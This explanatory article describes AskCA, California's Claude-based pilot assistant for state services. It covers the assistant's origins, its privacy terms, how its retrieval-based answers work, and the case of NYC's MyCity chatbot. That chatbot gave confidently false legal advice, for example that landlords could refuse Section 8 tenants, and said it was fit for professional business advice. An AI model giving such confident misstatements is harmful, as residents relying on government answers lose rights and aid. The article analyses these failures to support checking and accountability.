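# AskCA, California's AI assistant for state services, and its public pilot

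## What AskCA is and where it came from

AskCA is a prototype AI assistant that helps people in California find state and local government services. The user describes a situation in ordinary words, and AskCA returns an explanation, next steps and links to official pages. It uses Claude, a language model from the California company Anthropic. A language model is an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next. California's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) built AskCA and runs it at ask.ca.gov. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it on 9 September 2026 and invited adult residents to join a pilot, in which volunteers test the prototype and report on it.

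AskCA is meant to make a large government easier to navigate. ODI writes on AskCA's information page that California has "hundreds of agencies, departments, programs, and websites". Most residents who need help first have to work out which of them to approach. A family whose house has burned down, for example, might need a building permit from the county, a replacement driver's license from the state and disaster aid from the federal government.

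ODI groups services by life event, such as losing a home or starting a business, rather than by department. The California Governor's Office, in *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool* (2026), gave four examples: finding a job, starting a business, family services and disaster recovery. The job topic on the opening screen is narrower, offering help with finding a *state* job, and ODI's information page uses the same phrase. A person looking for work outside government may therefore get less help than the governor's list suggests.

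AskCA does less so far than its makers hope it will. In the September release, ODI director Jeffery Marino described it as a step toward "a vision of a service-integrated tool" that would streamline logins and bring departments' services into a single experience. ODI says the prototype points people to trusted resources, explains complex topics in plain language and answers in English and Spanish. It doesn't list filing an application, checking on a claim or signing in to an account among the functions. In StateScoop's *California launches AI assistant to help residents navigate state services*, Sophia Fox-Sowell thought the next test would be whether AskCA can go beyond retrieval and actually connect residents with services. Retrieval means looking up passages in chosen sources and giving them to a language model to answer from.

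Other states tried similar assistants before California did. Texas and Georgia already have them on government websites, StateScoop reported, and a pilot at Nebraska's motor vehicle department produced more than 3,400 referrals to online services and cut call volume by 20% in some areas. The Nebraska pilot covered one department with a fairly well-defined set of tasks. ODI's project is much broader, since people may ask AskCA about any part of state government and much of county government.

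### The state bodies behind it

The California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) is a group of technology specialists who help other agencies use data, software and the design methods common in private companies. Under its *Conditions of use* (2026), which took effect on 30 September, ODI provides AskCA as a public service and monitors its operation. According to GovTech's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, ODI also runs a digital conversation platform, and the state has been using it to collect residents' views on AI policy, the third project to use the platform.

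The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) oversees ODI. Its secretary, Nick Maduros, promoted AskCA at its launch as a way to remove steps for residents. The California Department of Technology gives the project security support. The California Department of Human Resources (CalHR) is the first department to use AskCA's technology in a live service, a tool on the state's CalCareers website that suggests state jobs based on a résumé.

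Anthropic provides strategic guidance and technical assistance for AskCA. U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that lends technologists to governments, and RegLab, a research group at Stanford University, help measure how well AskCA performs. The governor's office also lists a partnership with 211, the telephone line that refers callers to local social services, but does not explain what 211 contributes.

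The two partners that help measure AskCA joined the project through the California Innovation Council, a panel of technology policy experts, and the Emerging Technology Accelerator, a set of formal partnerships for modernizing public services. Newsom had set up both the previous winter. *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (California Governor's Office, 2025) lists Dan Ho, who directs RegLab, and Krista Canellakis of U.S. Digital Response as members. Both belong to the council's working group on government services, which GovOps leads with ODI and the Department of Technology. Both organizations therefore also advise the state on this type of project. They are closer to AskCA than an outside auditor would be, though that is no reason to distrust their work.

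### From the fires to the announcement

The governor's office traces the prototype to the state's response to the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. StateScoop reports that the fires destroyed more than 16,000 homes, businesses and other buildings. GovTech's *State Announces AI Government Services Wayfinder, New Evaluation Laws* describes survivors' difficulty with recovery paperwork as the background to the tool. ODI's early research drew on fire recovery leaders and survivors from Altadena, one of the communities that burned.

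The fires led to other digital projects besides AskCA. In 2025, the state launched an AI tool to speed up the approval of building permits. It also opened Engaged California, an online forum where people affected by the fires discussed rebuilding for six months and left 2,500 comments. The California Governor's Office described the forum as a separate achievement in its AskCA release and did not claim that the comments shaped the assistant. It also did not give the date ODI started building AskCA or explain how a project about fire recovery expanded to include job seekers and business owners.

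Newsom issued Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026, the next date in the official account. A later order, the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), summarizes it as directing the state to protect civil rights and privacy when buying and using AI, while using the technology to make government work better. The governor's office introduced AskCA as "delivering on" the March order. But if the prototype did grow out of the fire response, the order probably gave official backing to existing work rather than starting it, because it came more than a year after the fires.

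The agreement with Anthropic followed on 29 June 2026. The governor's office dated the partnership to July in its AskCA release, apparently by mistake, since its own announcement of the deal is dated 29 June and the local press covered it the same day. Newsom introduced AskCA on 9 September and opened sign-ups for the pilot. At that point, CalHR planned to launch its résumé tool on 30 September.

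### The Anthropic agreement

The June agreement mainly covers software for government employees. State agencies, cities, and counties may buy Claude at half price, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). Anthropic also provides free workforce training, technical assistance, and advice from its developers on fitting the model into an office's work. The expected uses are everyday tasks such as drafting and summarizing documents and analyzing information. Agencies order through a new Department of Technology portal that lists AI tools and their prices, and Claude was the first AI productivity tool on it that every state agency could buy.

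Several agencies were using Claude before the deal. The Department of Motor Vehicles was using it for customer service and waiting times, and the Department of Health Care Services for internal tasks in the state's Medicaid program, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The Department of Technology and the state's emergency services office were using it to find and patch security flaws in state code. The California Governor's Office listed all of these uses in June but did not mention AskCA. The office linked the agreement to the assistant in only one sentence of its September release, where it credited the partnership for Anthropic's guidance and technical help. It did not disclose in either announcement whether ODI pays for the Claude model inside AskCA, or whether it pays the discounted rate.

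Maxwell (2026), in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*, an article for the San Francisco news site SFist, pointed out that the state had released no estimate of the costs or savings. Without a price or a number of users, nobody outside the government can calculate what the 50% discount is worth in dollars.

Maxwell also mentioned Anthropic's troubles with the federal government, more as context for the deal than as criticism of it. Earlier in June, the Trump administration had ordered the company to suspend access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, then partly restored access for a group of vetted American organizations. Maxwell quoted no opponent of the agreement, and neither did StateScoop in its September follow-up, so neither article includes a state response to objections.

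Newsom had already addressed jobs in the announcement, saying that AI "should not replace the human work of government". *California signs deal to bring Claude AI tools to government workers* (Padilla, 2026), a CBS Sacramento report, described the agreement in the same terms. Newsom's remark was a statement of intent, and the governor's office attached no staffing commitment to it.

Anthropic's discount was unusual in June, but on 4 December 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own statewide agreement. Eligible state and local agencies can get the business version of ChatGPT with no monthly per-user platform fee and 50% off usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. Like Anthropic's discount, the offer is for government employees.

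### Poppy, the assistant for state employees

California has a second AI assistant, Poppy, which is easy to confuse with AskCA because officials call both a "digital assistant" and Claude played a part in making both. Poppy is only for state employees, according to StateScoop's *Only California state employees can use Poppy, a new AI assistant*. A resident cannot ask Poppy about disaster aid, though the civil servant handling the case might use it to draft a letter about it.

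AskCA is at a much earlier stage than Poppy, the assistant the Department of Technology built for state employees with input from more than 20 departments. Employees use Poppy to draft documents, analyze large data sets and research policy, and it includes ready-made queries for common state business. Its pilot began in September 2025, GovTech reported, and the governor presented it publicly that December. On 1 July 2026, two days after the Anthropic announcement, the department opened it to state departments generally. By then more than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments had tried it, according to the department's *Poppy* (2026).

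The two assistants also differ in their dependence on suppliers. Poppy gives its users a choice of models from several companies. The California Governor's Office counted 11 of them in December 2025, and GovTech counted 10 the following July. The California Department of Technology says this variety is an advantage over single-vendor systems because it keeps the platform flexible as the technology changes. For AskCA, the governor's office has named only Claude. One model is simpler to test and maintain, which is useful in a prototype. But the department's argument also applies to AskCA, and the federal order of June 2026 showed how abruptly access to a particular model can stop. The governor's office did not say in its release whether ODI could move AskCA to another company's model.

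Security arrangements depend on who the users are. The California Governor's Office says Poppy runs on the state's own network, draws on public state data and does not use Californians' personal information. AskCA has to accept questions from anyone in the pilot, including people in a crisis who may type more about themselves than they need to.

### The laws signed on the same day

On 9 September, Newsom introduced AskCA and signed two laws on the independent auditing of AI systems, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. Reports have tended to cover the assistant and the laws together. GovTech included both in one article. In StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Fox-Sowell cited AskCA, Poppy and the Claude agreement as signs of how fast the state was expanding its own use of AI.

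The published record does not support the conclusion that California launched AskCA and passed the rules for checking it as one package. The California Governor's Office mentioned neither law in its AskCA release. In the statements on the signing that StateScoop quoted, Newsom spoke of recent AI incidents and the need for national regulation, but did not mention state services. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presented his SB 813 as a response to the threats posed by the most powerful AI systems and to inaction in Washington.

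AskCA and the laws share a date, a governor and an agency, GovOps. GovOps oversees the office that runs AskCA, and under AB 1405 it must also set up a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

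## Joining the pilot and asking a question

Any California resident aged 18 or over can volunteer to test AskCA, GovTech reported when sign-ups opened on 9 September 2026. Testers do not have to be US citizens, receive state benefits or know anything about AI. They sign up at ask.ca.gov and have to prove their age and residency at some point.

### Signing up

Volunteers can verify their identity in three ways, according to *We could not verify your identity*, a California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) page for people whose first attempt has failed. They can use Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service; share a California mobile driver's license, a digital version of the card kept on a phone; or type in their details. The page does not list which details are needed, and ODI does not specify whether the check comes at sign-up or just before the first question.

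Setting up the mobile license requires an iPhone XS or later, or a phone running Android 9 with the short-range radio used for contactless payments, according to the California DMV's *CA DMV Wallet*. The holder logs in to a DMV account, scans the physical card and then refreshes the digital one every 30 days. AskCA grew out of wildfire recovery, but someone who lost the card in a fire and has not yet replaced it could not complete the scan and would have to try one of the other two methods.

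Teenagers cannot be testers, but the site's rules do not bar them from using it entirely. In its *Privacy policy* (2026), the California Office of Data and Innovation tells people under 18 not to submit personal information and to use services that require it only with a parent or guardian. The policy covers all site visitors, so it does not lower the pilot's age limit.

The governor's office asked for volunteers but did not say how many it wanted or whether everyone who signs up will get access. The pilot would provide better evidence if ODI chose a group that resembles the state's population than if it accepted whoever heard the news and signed up.

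### What testers agree to

Testers' main job is to ask questions and report bad answers. AskCA's information page says that their feedback will improve the prototype and that ODI staff review conversations for gaps and errors. ODI also gives an email address for reporting mistakes and omissions.

Some testers may also take part in research or answer surveys. *Research participant rights*, from the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI), lists opinions and session recordings as examples of what ODI collects. It does not define "session recording", which could mean anything from a log of clicks to a video of an interview. Researchers may also ask for a zip code to compare experiences in different areas. Surveys on the site can collect text, audio, video and images that respondents choose to upload.

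Participation is voluntary. Testers can skip questions or leave the study at any time, and ODI promises that doing so will not affect their current or future access to state services. This promise matters most to the people the pilot most needs, such as families waiting for a decision on aid, who might otherwise worry that dropping out of a government study would count against them.

The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Privacy notice on collection* (2026) warns that withholding personal information "may impact your ability to receive services and future engagement with AskCA". Read in isolation, this seems to contradict the promise to testers in the participant rights. It more likely means only that a person who gives no email address cannot get a reply, and that one who gives no zip code may get results that are less local. The promise is also more specific than the warning,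 because ODI wrote it for the pilot. ODI could remove the doubt by rewriting the warning.

Testers may skip questions or refuse a survey and keep chatting, but they cannot opt out of monitoring. Under the conditions of use, anyone who uses AskCA consents to the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) monitoring how it operates, and anyone who disagrees with the conditions is supposed to leave the site. The section "What happens to what users type" covers how long ODI keeps chats and study data.

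### When the pilot began and where it stands

Testing probably began around the start of October 2026. In *California launches 'Ask CA' AI tool to help residents access government services*, its story on the September announcement, Fox LA reported that the pilot phase would start "next month". The conditions of use, privacy policy and privacy notice all took effect on 30 September, which is consistent with an October start. But Fox LA seems to be the only outlet that gave a month, and the effective dates don't establish when testing began.

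Members of the public had tried the tool before the pilot. The California Governor's Office's *Government, made easier* (2026) lists more than 140 fire recovery leaders and Altadena survivors, a dozen job seekers at a CalHR job fair and more than 100 general testers in the state's early research and testing. More than half of these roughly 250 people were fire recovery leaders or survivors. The report lists no separate group of business owners or parents looking for family services. Some of the general testers may have asked about those subjects, but disaster recovery clearly had the most attention before the pilot opened.

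News since then has mostly been about the résumé tool on CalCareers. *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs* (2026), a report based on the governor's announcement of 19 October, still called AskCA a prototype. The next day, MyNewsLA's *CalCareers Develops AI for Job Seekers* (2026) reported about 21,500 clicks and said nearly 8,000 people had submitted résumés or other information. Those people were using the résumé tool, which is open to everyone, not testing AskCA.

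As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have published the number of testers, a confirmed start date or an end date for the pilot. It also has not announced when AskCA will open to the general public.

### The services it covers

The governor's office introduced its four life events with "for example", so the list was not meant to be complete. The state has described the same areas in different ways.

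| Life event | Governor's announcement | Suggested topics on the opening screen | Examples on the information page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Finding a job | Finding a state job | Finding a state job |
| Business | Starting a business | Running a business | None |
| Family | Family services | None | Having a child |
| Disaster | Disaster recovery | Recovering from a disaster | Recovering from a disaster |

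Disaster recovery is the only topic described the same way throughout. The opening screen pictured in the announcement doesn't suggest family services as a topic, so a new parent would have to think to ask about them. Users can type any question into the box below the suggestions.

For every life event, AskCA answers with an explanation, next steps and links. Someone planning to start a business might learn which registrations and permits to look into and get links to the offices that issue them. A new parent might get a list of programs to look at. ODI has not published sample answers for the four areas, so these examples are guesses at what a good reply would contain.

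Users still have to apply for programs themselves. Two sources mention applications, but neither is good evidence that AskCA can file a form. Fox LA wrote that the tool would help with "applying for disaster relief", but it was paraphrasing an announcement in which the governor's office spoke only of disaster recovery. The privacy notice mentions "processing applications" in a general list of uses of personal information, next to newsletters and subpoenas, and the phrase looks like standard wording for a government website. ODI also has not described AskCA deciding whether a person is eligible for anything. If AskCA tells a user that a program "may" cover them, the agency that runs the program still makes the decision.

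Chris Cheetham-West, a technology expert, told Fox LA that the tool sounded as though it would initially help people "navigate the website a little bit easier". He thought its advantage over a general chatbot was that the state had tailored it to government agencies.

The state already has some of what it needs for the joined-up logins and services that ODI is aiming for. The California Department of Technology's *California Digital ID Framework* outlines a single identity service that residents could use to reach all online state services, and the department says its connection to Login.gov is complete and working. AskCA also accepts Login.gov, but only to confirm that a tester is an adult Californian. ODI has not described any way to carry that login into an account at the DMV or the unemployment office, so for now a person whom AskCA sends to three agencies should expect to deal with each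 separately.

### Typing, speaking or attaching a file

Pictures in the governor's announcement show an opening screen with the question "How can AskCA help you today?" over a blue-tinted Yosemite landscape and a text box underneath. The user can type a question, speak it or attach something. Speaking should help people who find typing difficult or who are asking from a phone in a shelter.

Attachments need more care because an official letter that someone wants explained usually includes a name, an address and a case number. The California Office of Data and Innovation asks users to keep addresses, email addresses and protected health information out of the chat, and its conditions of use add Social Security numbers. The state has not published guidance on what kinds of file AskCA accepts or how to prepare them. Typing out only the confusing sentence is safer than uploading the whole letter.

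ODI lists no language besides English and Spanish, and it does not specify whether spoken questions work equally well in both.

Users can also choose to give a zip code, which AskCA may use to find nearby services. A zip code covers thousands of people, so it reveals much less than a street address, but it is often enough to identify the right county. StateScoop reported that Maricopa County, Arizona, and Washington, D.C., are connecting AI assistants to mapping systems to answer questions about particular locations. ODI has not described anything similar for AskCA.

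### An example: a renter from Altadena

The following case and its questions are invented. A woman rented an apartment in Altadena, lost it in the January 2025 fire and is staying with relatives in another part of Los Angeles County. In December 2026 she opens AskCA and types, "I lost my home in the fire. What help can I get?"

Her question is a natural one, but it leaves out nearly all the facts that determine the answer. AskCA cannot tell which fire she means, where she lived or whether she owned her home. Much of the public help after a fire is for clearing land and rebuilding, which does not help a tenant. If AskCA wrongly assumes that she is a homeowner, it could give her a clear, accurate and well-linked answer about building permits that would not help her.

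It would be better to write, "I rented an apartment in Altadena that burned down in the January 2025 fire. I had no renters insurance. Which federal, state and county programs can still help me with rent and furniture, and what are the deadlines?"

She has added five facts about her situation, none of which identifies her, and left out her name, old street address, email address and any case numbers. This is roughly what ODI means when it asks people to explain their situation with "no personal information", which can seem contradictory at first. Health is harder to handle this way, but if she also lost medical equipment, she can ask, without describing her own condition, where fire survivors go to replace it.

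A complete answer would cover all three levels of government. After a major disaster, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives grants to both renters and owners for temporary housing and lost belongings. The federal Small Business Administration also makes disaster loans to renters. The Franchise Tax Board, which collects state income tax, allows deductions for some disaster losses. Altadena has no city government, so the relevant local programs are Los Angeles County's, including any rent relief for people the fires displaced.

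The word "still" may be the most important part of her question. FEMA normally takes applications for about two months after a disaster is declared, so by December 2026 she has very probably missed the main round. An answer that sent her to FEMA without mentioning this would name the right program but waste her time. A good answer would start with whatever remains open, then give the closing date and explain whether late applications are possible.

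Her choice of zip code can also change the result. Her old zip code suits questions about aid tied to the lost apartment, while a search for a food bank or school should use the one where she is living now. She can ask about these separately in the same chat, because the California Office of Data and Innovation saves what a user has written so that AskCA can refer back to it. A lost driver's license is also better handled in a separate question, because it involves a different agency. If the answer leaves out the county, she can ask for county programs by name or call 211 and ask a person the same question.

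## How an answer is produced and how to check it

AskCA retrieves official material before it answers the renter's question, a method that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own would write from what it absorbed in training, which may be out of date and probably includes little about county rent programs. RAG requires only the lookup. Builders may or may not add a check on the quality of the material, and accurate answers are intended but not guaranteed. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) is therefore generous in describing RAG as a combination of search tools and language models that looks up outside data, checks its quality and produces accurate answers.

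### From the question to the reply

Before anyone asks a question, the builders gather the pages they want the assistant to use, cut them into passages and store them in a knowledge base that software can search by meaning as well as by keyword. In vanderoffice's *Building GenAI Chatbots for Government*, a set of slides by an individual, the builders also remove duplicates, test the links, and have subject experts write 20 to 30 deliberately difficult questions to expose gaps. One assistant in the slides, WaterBot, has 128 documents in eight categories. An assistant for all of California's government would need far more, and ODI has not published how it prepares its own collection.

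When a question arrives, the software has to determine what to search for. The renter, for example, asks about rent, furniture and deadlines in one message. Some systems use the language model to rewrite such a message as several searches. Others turn the whole message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and look for stored passages with similar numbers.

The search ranks the passages it finds and gives the model only the top few. If the county's rent relief page isn't among them, the reply will probably leave it out, however well the model writes.

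The software then gives the model the chosen passages, the question and standing instructions, such as to use plain language, keep to the passages and include links. The model writes the reply a piece at a time. The passages make each sentence much more likely to be correct, but because the model is still predicting text, it can combine details of two similar programs or drop an exception while simplifying a paragraph.

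### What the state has described

ODI describes the process in three steps on AskCA's information page. The September announcement, *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2026), also mentions the knowledge base, the experts and 211. Together, the two sources leave much of the process unexplained.

| Stage | What the state has said | What it has not disclosed |
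|---|---|---|
| Preparing sources | ODI built a knowledge base with Claude | Which sites it includes and how often ODI updates them |
| Interpreting the question | Users describe their situation and may give a zip code | Whether AskCA asks for a missing fact, such as the county |
| Searching | AskCA searches state, federal and county sources in real time | Whether it searches live websites or stored copies |
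| Writing the reply | Claude writes it, with direct links | The version of Claude, and what happens when the search finds nothing |
| Reviewing | Experts inform the responses, and staff review conversations | Whether anyone reviews an answer before the user sees it |
| Referring to 211 | The state has a partnership with 211 | What 211 contributes |

A knowledge base is a prepared collection, but a search "in real time" suggests that AskCA fetches pages when a user asks a question. It may do both, or it may search stored copies quickly. The difference matters most for deadlines. A stored copy becomes outdated when a department edits its page, but a live search can return a page that nobody at ODI has vetted.

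Claude's role in building the knowledge base is also unclear. Claude may have sorted and summarized official pages, or ODI may only have designed the knowledge base for Claude to use. If Claude wrote summaries, many answers could repeat a mistake from one of them.

ODI's list of sources doesn't include cities. This doesn't affect the renter, because Altadena has no city government. But a family that lost a house in Pacific Palisades the same week needs a building permit from the City of Los Angeles. The announcement promised help with local services, so AskCA may well search some city pages too.

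A newer version of Claude can answer the same question differently, so nobody outside the project can tell whether an old test result still applies without knowing which version AskCA uses.

Review is the most important gap. The Office of Governor Newsom says the state's experts are "continually helping to inform the responses". StateScoop reported that they would help validate responses, which is a stronger claim because it suggests that someone approves what AskCA writes, whereas informing could mean correcting source material or advising on common questions. An official could hardly read every reply during a live chat, so very likely nobody does. The staff review that ODI describes would then come after the reply, in time to help the next person with the same question but perhaps not the first.

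### What 211 could add

The 211 helpline does by phone much of what AskCA attempts by text, but people give the answers. United Ways of California's *What It Takes to Keep 211 Running in CA* (2026) describes trained specialists available around the clock in more than 150 languages. California's 211 services answered 1.8 million calls and texts in 2025. After the January fires, they handled more than 41,000 contacts about the disaster and worked with Airbnb and Hilton to help 14,000 people get housing.

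The helpline also has a database that would be valuable to AskCA. Local 211 organizations keep their own listings current, and United Ways maintains a shared set of state and national resources. The listings need constant updates because food pantries change their hours and rent programs can suddenly run out of money. Access to them could fill gaps in official websites, especially on charities. But the partnership might equally mean that AskCA just gives people the helpline's number. 211 California's *211 Lead Entity Annual Report 2025* lists ODI among the organizations that the network's statewide body engaged with that year. The contact therefore began well before the launch, though the report doesn't describe its purpose.

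Some residents cannot use 211 as a backup. 211 California reported that 15 counties had no regular service at the end of 2025. Twelve of them had an emergency service until its funding expired in 2023. United Ways of California said that more than 722,000 people live in the 15 rural counties with limited or no service, and that the state gives 211 providers no financial support. A caller in one of these counties may reach only a recorded menu.

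### Whether "verified sources" back the answers

At the launch, the Office of Governor Newsom claimed that the work of the experts "ensures that answers provided are backed by verified sources". This is plausible if it means only that AskCA draws on official pages, and doing so has some value because a DMV page is more likely to be right than an online forum. But most people would also take it to mean that somebody has checked that the page is current and that it supports what AskCA has written. The state has published no evidence of either check.

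Expert input could improve the pages and the instructions, but it could not ensure that a particular reply matches its source, because Claude writes the reply afterward. ODI warns users that AskCA may give information that is wrong, outdated or unsuited to their situation. "Drawn from official sources" would be a fairer description until the state publishes test results. No independent test of AskCA's answers appears to have been published by early December 2026. The section "Judging whether the pilot works" covers the accuracy of other government assistants.

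### How a reply can still fail

Official sources leave room for several kinds of error. The examples here are invented, apart from one from the state's fire agency.

If a department extends an application deadline from October to December but AskCA uses an old copy of the page, a user who still has two months to apply could give up. Outdated information has already been a problem for Ask CAL FIRE, a chatbot that California's fire protection agency launched in May 2025. A month later, it gave containment figures for a fire in San Bernardino County that were almost a week old, according to the R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*. Figures that old could be worse than none for a resident deciding whether to leave home.

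AskCA can also give accurate information for the wrong county. A man who lives in Vallejo, in Solano County, wants to open a café in Napa. He types his home zip code, and AskCA sends him to Solano County's food permit office. The link works and the instructions are accurate, but he needs Napa County's office.

Models tend to drop conditions when they shorten a page. For example, if a county website offers free child care to working parents below an income limit, AskCA might reply that "parents in your county can get free child care". This is probably the hardest error to notice, because the program exists, the agency is the correct one and the page seems to confirm the reply. The parent has to read as far as the income limit to find the problem.

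AskCA sometimes links to a page that doesn't support its answer. For example, it tells a business owner that a license renewal has a 30-day grace period and links to the licensing agency's page, which explains how to renew but doesn't mention a grace period. The link makes the owner more likely to believe the claim.

Finally, AskCA may answer confidently even when the program a user asks about doesn't exist. Suppose a renter asks which state grant replaces furniture lost in a fire, and there is no such grant. The best reply is that AskCA found none, along with an office to contact. A model that tends to answer every question with a program might instead describe a federal grant as a state one or make up a grant's name.

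### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City made several of these mistakes with a public chatbot for business owners, launched in October 2023 under Mayor Eric Adams as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages. The Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* called it a beta, or test version.

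About five months later, reporters asked the bot whether landlords had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a form of federal rent assistance. The bot said no, according to The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published on 29 March 2024. This was wrong because New York landlords generally may not turn tenants away because of their source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings where the owner or the owner's family lives. One reporter got the correct answer at one point, but when ten staff members asked the question separately, all ten got the wrong one.

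The bot also told reporters that employers could take workers' tips and that restaurants could refuse cash. It stated flatly that the city had no regulation on refusing cash, although the council had passed one in 2020. One likely explanation is that the search found no passage about the law and the model then wrongly answered that none existed. The Markup found similar errors in other languages, so AskCA's Spanish answers need separate testing. The site directed users to verify answers through the links, but the bot often gave none.

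Adams admitted that the bot was "wrong in some areas" but left it online. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that the bot was still giving bad advice days after the story. It said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten as long as it told customers.

New York City's first visible fix was a stronger warning that told users to double-check answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). When reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

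The city's technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told a council hearing in September 2024 that the city had upgraded the bot from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that summer, and that the bot now turned away questions outside its scope. The transcript, citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), also records council member Jennifer Gutiérrez's objection that people had received inaccurate information about permits as recently as the previous week. Fraser replied, without giving figures, that the city had checked every time users had asked the questions in the press reports and had found few other errors. By then, more than 19,000 people had queried the bot, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

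Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city still uses AI in its 311 app, where residents can upload a photo and Microsoft's AI matches it to a service request, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

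The Markup could not tell whether anyone had acted on the bot's false answers, although the head of a restaurant association said a business owner had warned him about them.

AskCA may not be as bad as MyCity's bot. Models have improved enormously since 2024, and AskCA's users are volunteer testers, whereas anyone could open MyCity's bot. But newer models still make factual mistakes about government. Chatbots were getting voting facts wrong in the week of the November 2026 elections, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). New York also had official pages, a beta label and a promise to improve, so California needs to show that its safeguards work better. It could do this by publishing how AskCA handles questions like those the reporters asked.

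### Who bears the risk of a wrong answer

Under AskCA's conditions of use, people use the assistant at their own risk and should always confirm important information with the agency concerned. The California Office of Data and Innovation "values, but does not guarantee" the accuracy of what AskCA provides. The office disclaims liability for errors and omissions and takes no responsibility for the content of other websites, including those AskCA links to.

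There is a good case for such terms in a prototype, because ODI cannot learn what residents will ask, or how AskCA will fail, without letting some of them use it. If ODI had to guarantee every answer, it would need to cancel the pilot or limit AskCA to a short list of safe questions. The warning is also true, and testers are better off knowing it. New York defended its bot in much the same way. Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) reports a city spokesperson as saying that the site clearly marked the bot as a beta, told users to double-check its answers and had already given thousands of people accurate ones.

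Critics thought a disclaimer was not enough when the advice came from a government. Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that people place a different level of trust in government, and that officials should consider the damage if someone follows bad advice. New York's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, had told a panel in March 2024, while promoting the bot, that government must not lose trust "even one time", according to a recording quoted by The Markup.

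The objection is stronger for AskCA than it was for a business chatbot. AskCA is for people who don't know which office to approach, and some of them will have just lost a home. Telling them to confirm everything with the right office leaves them with part of the problem they started with. A wrong "no" may also do more damage than a wrong "yes", because people who apply for aid will find out if they don't qualify, but people who wrongly believe they don't qualify may never call.

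The terms are reasonable for volunteers who have agreed to look for mistakes. They will be much harder to defend once AskCA opens to everyone, unless the warning appears next to the answers and users can easily reach a person. The section "The auditor laws and the rules that apply to AskCA" explains what the law requires on both points.

### Checking an answer

Suppose AskCA tells the renter that Los Angeles County has rent relief for people displaced by the fire, that she can apply until 15 January, and that she can follow a link for details. The program and date are invented, but she could check any similar answer in the same way. Asking AskCA again would not show whether the answer is right, since ten people in New York all asked one question and got the same wrong answer.

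1. Open the link and look for the claim itself. She should find both the rent relief and the 15 January deadline on the page. If the link leads to a general home page, or the page leaves out the deadline, she has not confirmed it.

2. Check the date and the jurisdiction. Many government pages show when staff last updated them. If this one doesn't, the year on the application form or the name of the disaster may help, because a page about an earlier fire can look current. She should also make sure that the program belongs to Los Angeles County and covers Altadena, rather than only a neighboring city.

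3. Confirm the deadline and eligibility with the agency. She should take the phone number or email address from the agency's own website and ask a specific question, such as "Can a renter who had no insurance still apply, and by what date?" It is worth writing down the answer, the date and the name of the person who gave it. She should make this call even if AskCA's reply suggests that she doesn't qualify. If she cannot tell which office to contact, 211 can help in the counties it serves.

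4. Report any error to ODI at askca@innovation.ca.gov. A useful report includes the question, the wrong part of the reply and a link to the page with the correct information, but no personal details. She should send it soon, because the California Office of Data and Innovation keeps a record of each chat for only 60 days before deleting or anonymizing it. If the mistake is on the agency's own page, she should tell that agency as well, since ODI may not be able to correct another department's website.

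## Matching a résumé to state jobs

California's departments fill vacancies under job classifications, civil service categories that each have their own requirements and usually their own exam. Anyone who wants a state job first has to learn what the state calls it. The state had roughly 2,600 classifications in late 2025, according to CalHR's *California Fast-Tracks Hiring* (2025). Skills Matching, the résumé tool on CalCareers, suggests classifications that might suit a job seeker.

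### Why state jobs are hard to find

Every state job has two titles, a working title and an official classification. The Office of Data and Innovation's *Applying for a civil service job* gives examples from the office's own staff, where the user experience researcher is officially a Research Data Specialist and the full stack developer is an IT Specialist. The office advises applicants to focus on the working title, which usually resembles the one a private company would use. That helps people understand a posting, but they also need to know the classification because the requirements and exam are tied to it.

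The state has been cutting the number of job titles. On 1 January 2026 it merged 67 general office and administrative classifications, covering more than 32,000 positions, into eight. Work on the merger began in 2015, according to CalHR's *Generalist Class Consolidation*. The new requirements are also broader, giving customer service the same weight as analytical work and treating experience inside and outside government equally. These changes help every applicant, whether or not they use Skills Matching.

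California had received more than 1.4 million state job applications in 2025 by mid-November, according to CalHR. The state hires about 20,000 people a year, according to Abridged's *California recruits thousands of state workers a year* (2026). That is about 70 applications for every hire, yet 15.7% of positions were vacant. CalHR director Monica Erickson told Abridged that too many people send the same application for every job and fail to show how their qualifications fit. A matching tool would therefore be most useful if it led people to apply for fewer, better-chosen jobs.

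### From résumé to application

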